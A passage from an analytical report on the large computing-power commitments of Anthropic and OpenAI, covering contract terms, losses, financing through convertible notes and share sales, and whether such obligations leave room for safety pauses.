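| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
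| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or capacity not delivered |

Anthropic put its total at $518 billion or more in a confidential draft from September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Financial Express reports that the company left the total blank in the October filing, then gave $895.4 billion in a revised version. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a later figure of $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion in deals without fixed amounts.

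Anthropic's payments on the $895.4 billion run to 2045 and its revenue is growing fast, so the total exaggerates the danger, even though it is about 55 times the company's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $70 billion falls due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so its computing bill for the next year is roughly equal to its current annual revenue, before staff costs.

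Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but this is a poor measure of its spending. About $72 billion of the loss came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders and Anthropic has to record a loss, although it pays out no cash. thezvi points out that the company still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised at the end of June. Its ordinary business made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

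Anthropic has not yet spent most of what it has raised, and most of its computing bills are still to come. Its good results may even mean that it ordered too little computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links the improvement to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, since its computing costs did not rise when demand surged. That fits Amodei's view that a laboratory makes profits when it has underestimated demand.

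### What OpenAI has ordered

In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years (Malay Mail, 2025). He expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year and grow to hundreds of billions by 2030. OpenAI has changed its planned spending several times since. The table's averages for 2026 to 2030 are taken over five years.

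| Date of figure | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | $150 billion |

OpenAI presented the February figure to investors as a more moderate target. But by July it planned to spend almost as much per year as under the $1.4 trillion plan, according to the presentation described in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Stan notes that some of the increase may reflect a broader definition, because the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power. The December figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). None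 of these figures measures what OpenAI has to pay under signed contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts that amount at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI has not published accounts, and most of the cancellation terms are unknown.

Altman has defended ordering computing power so far ahead of revenue. CIOL, an Indian technology site, quotes him arguing that having too little is "more significant and more likely" than having too much. He wrote that large projects take years to build and that OpenAI already had to limit what customers could do. He also said governments should not rescue OpenAI if it got this wrong, because companies that fail should be left to the market.

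Altman's claim is partly a forecast, and it needs to be a confident one. In the invented example, a shortage costs the firm $25 billion in missed profit, while excess capacity costs it $50 billion. To justify the large order, a shortage would have to be at least twice as likely as excess capacity, not just "more likely". Altman could answer that a shortage would hurt OpenAI beyond the missed profit, since the company might also fall behind in research.

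OpenAI's results show why some people inside the company were nervous. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), but it spent $34 billion that year, a loss of about $21 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives a net loss of about $38.5 billion from the audited accounts, so other items must have added about $17.5 billion.

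In early 2026 OpenAI missed its internal targets for revenue and users. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* cites reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Directors were also questioning Altman's strategy of ordering ever more capacity. Altman and Friar dismissed reports that they disagreed.

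Sales jumped after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, then stalled again. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report, cites sources who blame the cool reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, when revenue had already been flat for about seven weeks, so its reception can explain only part of the stall.

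OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. In the spring, it expected the 2026 figure to be $25 billion. It has told investors that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. To achieve that, its annualised revenue would have to average more than twice the November level over the year.

### Ways to limit the loss

Amodei thought no hedge could cover a trillion-dollar mistake, but both companies have ways to survive a smaller one. The simplest is a contract the buyer can leave. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, so a 90-day notice period would cost it a little over $9 billion. It owes Amazon the full minimum however little it uses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total is subject to conditions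 or termination rights, which leaves about three-quarters firmly committed.

Flexible contracts also have drawbacks. Anthropic says short-term capacity usually costs more per unit. SpaceX can also end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and it owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. If AI progress suddenly sped up, SpaceX might want its computers back when Anthropic most needed them.

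SpaceX, which had more computers than xAI was using, is another example of resale. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes an earlier version of SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year for the unused capacity. Resale works when one company has ordered too much and another too little. If AI disappoints everywhere, all the laboratories will have spare capacity at once and few buyers for it.

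Old hardware also loses value quickly as computation gets cheaper. Google's specialised chips, which Anthropic leases through Broadcom, may be especially hard to pass on to other users. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

Suppliers have taken on some of the risk by investing in their customers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computers. Amodei sees nothing inherently wrong with such deals, though he accepts that a company can overextend itself. The deals give the supplier a reason to keep its customer solvent, but a supplier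 that has both lent to a customer and built data centres for it loses money on both if the customer fails.

Some of this support becomes more expensive when revenue is late. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to help pay for its leases. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $42 billion of notes would buy shares worth more than $49 billion.

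Broadcom has also partly guaranteed one $63 billion leasing deal. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment has to be sold, Broadcom will make up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders could still lose the remaining $11 billion. The guarantee mainly protects the lenders, but it also helps Anthropic to borrow.

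Selling shares is the best protection against a wrong date, because shareholders have no right to their money back in any particular year. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's November sale at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion in planned private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $2 billion of this went to the founders for their own shares, leaving about $105 billion for the company. That would pay for a year and a half of computing at the next year's rate.

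But a company can sell shares on good terms only while investors are optimistic. Anthropic did so after technology shares had fallen by more than a tenth in six weeks. OpenAI cut the target for its latest private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. It has also put off its stock market listing until 2027. Altman said the delay was to deal with safety concerns, while Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

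### Whether a company with these bills can slow down

A company that pauses for safety still has to pay for its computing power. Anthropic's bill is $70 billion a year, or almost $6 billion a month. How much a pause would hurt the company depends on which activities it stops.

A short pause in training might raise Anthropic's revenue. The company says customers want more computing power than it can supply, and about two-thirds of its computing power goes to training, research and internal use. During a pause, it could move some of that to paying customers. The benefit would fade as rivals released better models, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Holding back a finished model costs more than pausing training, because the company has already paid for the training and has nothing new to sell.

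Anthropic could also afford a fairly long pause. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, and the share sale brought the total to roughly $250 billion. If six months without new models halved its sales, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue. But it owes more than $450 billion by 2030, so it needs at least $200 billion from customers or new investors. A pause of several years would probably bankrupt it unless its suppliers agreed to wait for payment.

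The terms of Anthropic's borrowing make even a moderate pause harder. If lower sales caused it to miss its revenue conditions, the interest on any Broadcom notes would rise. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. A company that slowed its expansion for safety reasons could therefore lose sales, pay more interest and wait longer for its loans.

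OpenAI has less financial room, since it is spending cash quickly and struggling to raise more. Yet it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks. Large spending commitments have evidently not prevented short pauses, but neither company has tried a pause long enough to threaten its ability to make its payments.

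The effect of these bills is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admitted in February that his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, but a laboratory with no debts would feel such pressure too. Google can pay for its data centres with advertising profits, and it still released new models rapidly that autumn. thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow down in other ways only if the industry does. Fear of rivals would lead to the same policy even if Anthropic had no debts.

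During an industry-wide pause, AI companies would not have to fear being overtaken by rivals, but they would still have to pay for computing power. Of the contract exits Tom's Hardware lists, only the SpaceX notice period would let Anthropic stop paying if a regulator halted training. Over the wait of up to 90 days that Amodei proposed, Anthropic would owe more than $17 billion for computing power, although it could keep selling its existing models. Future contracts could let buyers postpone deliveries during a government-ordered pause. Suppliers would charge for that option, but the companies calling for such a pause have a good reason to pay for it.

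### The danger of ordering too little

Anthropic and OpenAI both believe they must be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, so running short of computing power threatens their missions as well as their profits. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that without enough computing power, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers properly. Safety research also needs computing power, and a company that is short of it will be tempted to put paying customers first.

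Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026 when demand for its coding and office tools took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In its rush to find more, it rented from a competitor's owner and relied more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop rival AI. Those three companies' cloud businesses already accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Ordering earlier might have left Anthropic more independent.

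Anthropic kept its place at the frontier despite the shortage. Its revenue in the third quarter was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, although OpenAI had placed its largest orders earlier. This is only one year's evidence, and Anthropic was lucky that SpaceX had spare computers to rent out. If AI progress had surprised every laboratory at once, there might have been none left to rent at any price.

The risk of a shortage justifies ordering a lot of computing power, but not so much that the company's survival depends on one forecast being right. A company short of computers can still sell what it has, train smaller models and try to buy more. But if Anthropic or OpenAI went bankrupt, its creditors would probably want to sell its models to the highest bidder, who might have no interest in its mission.
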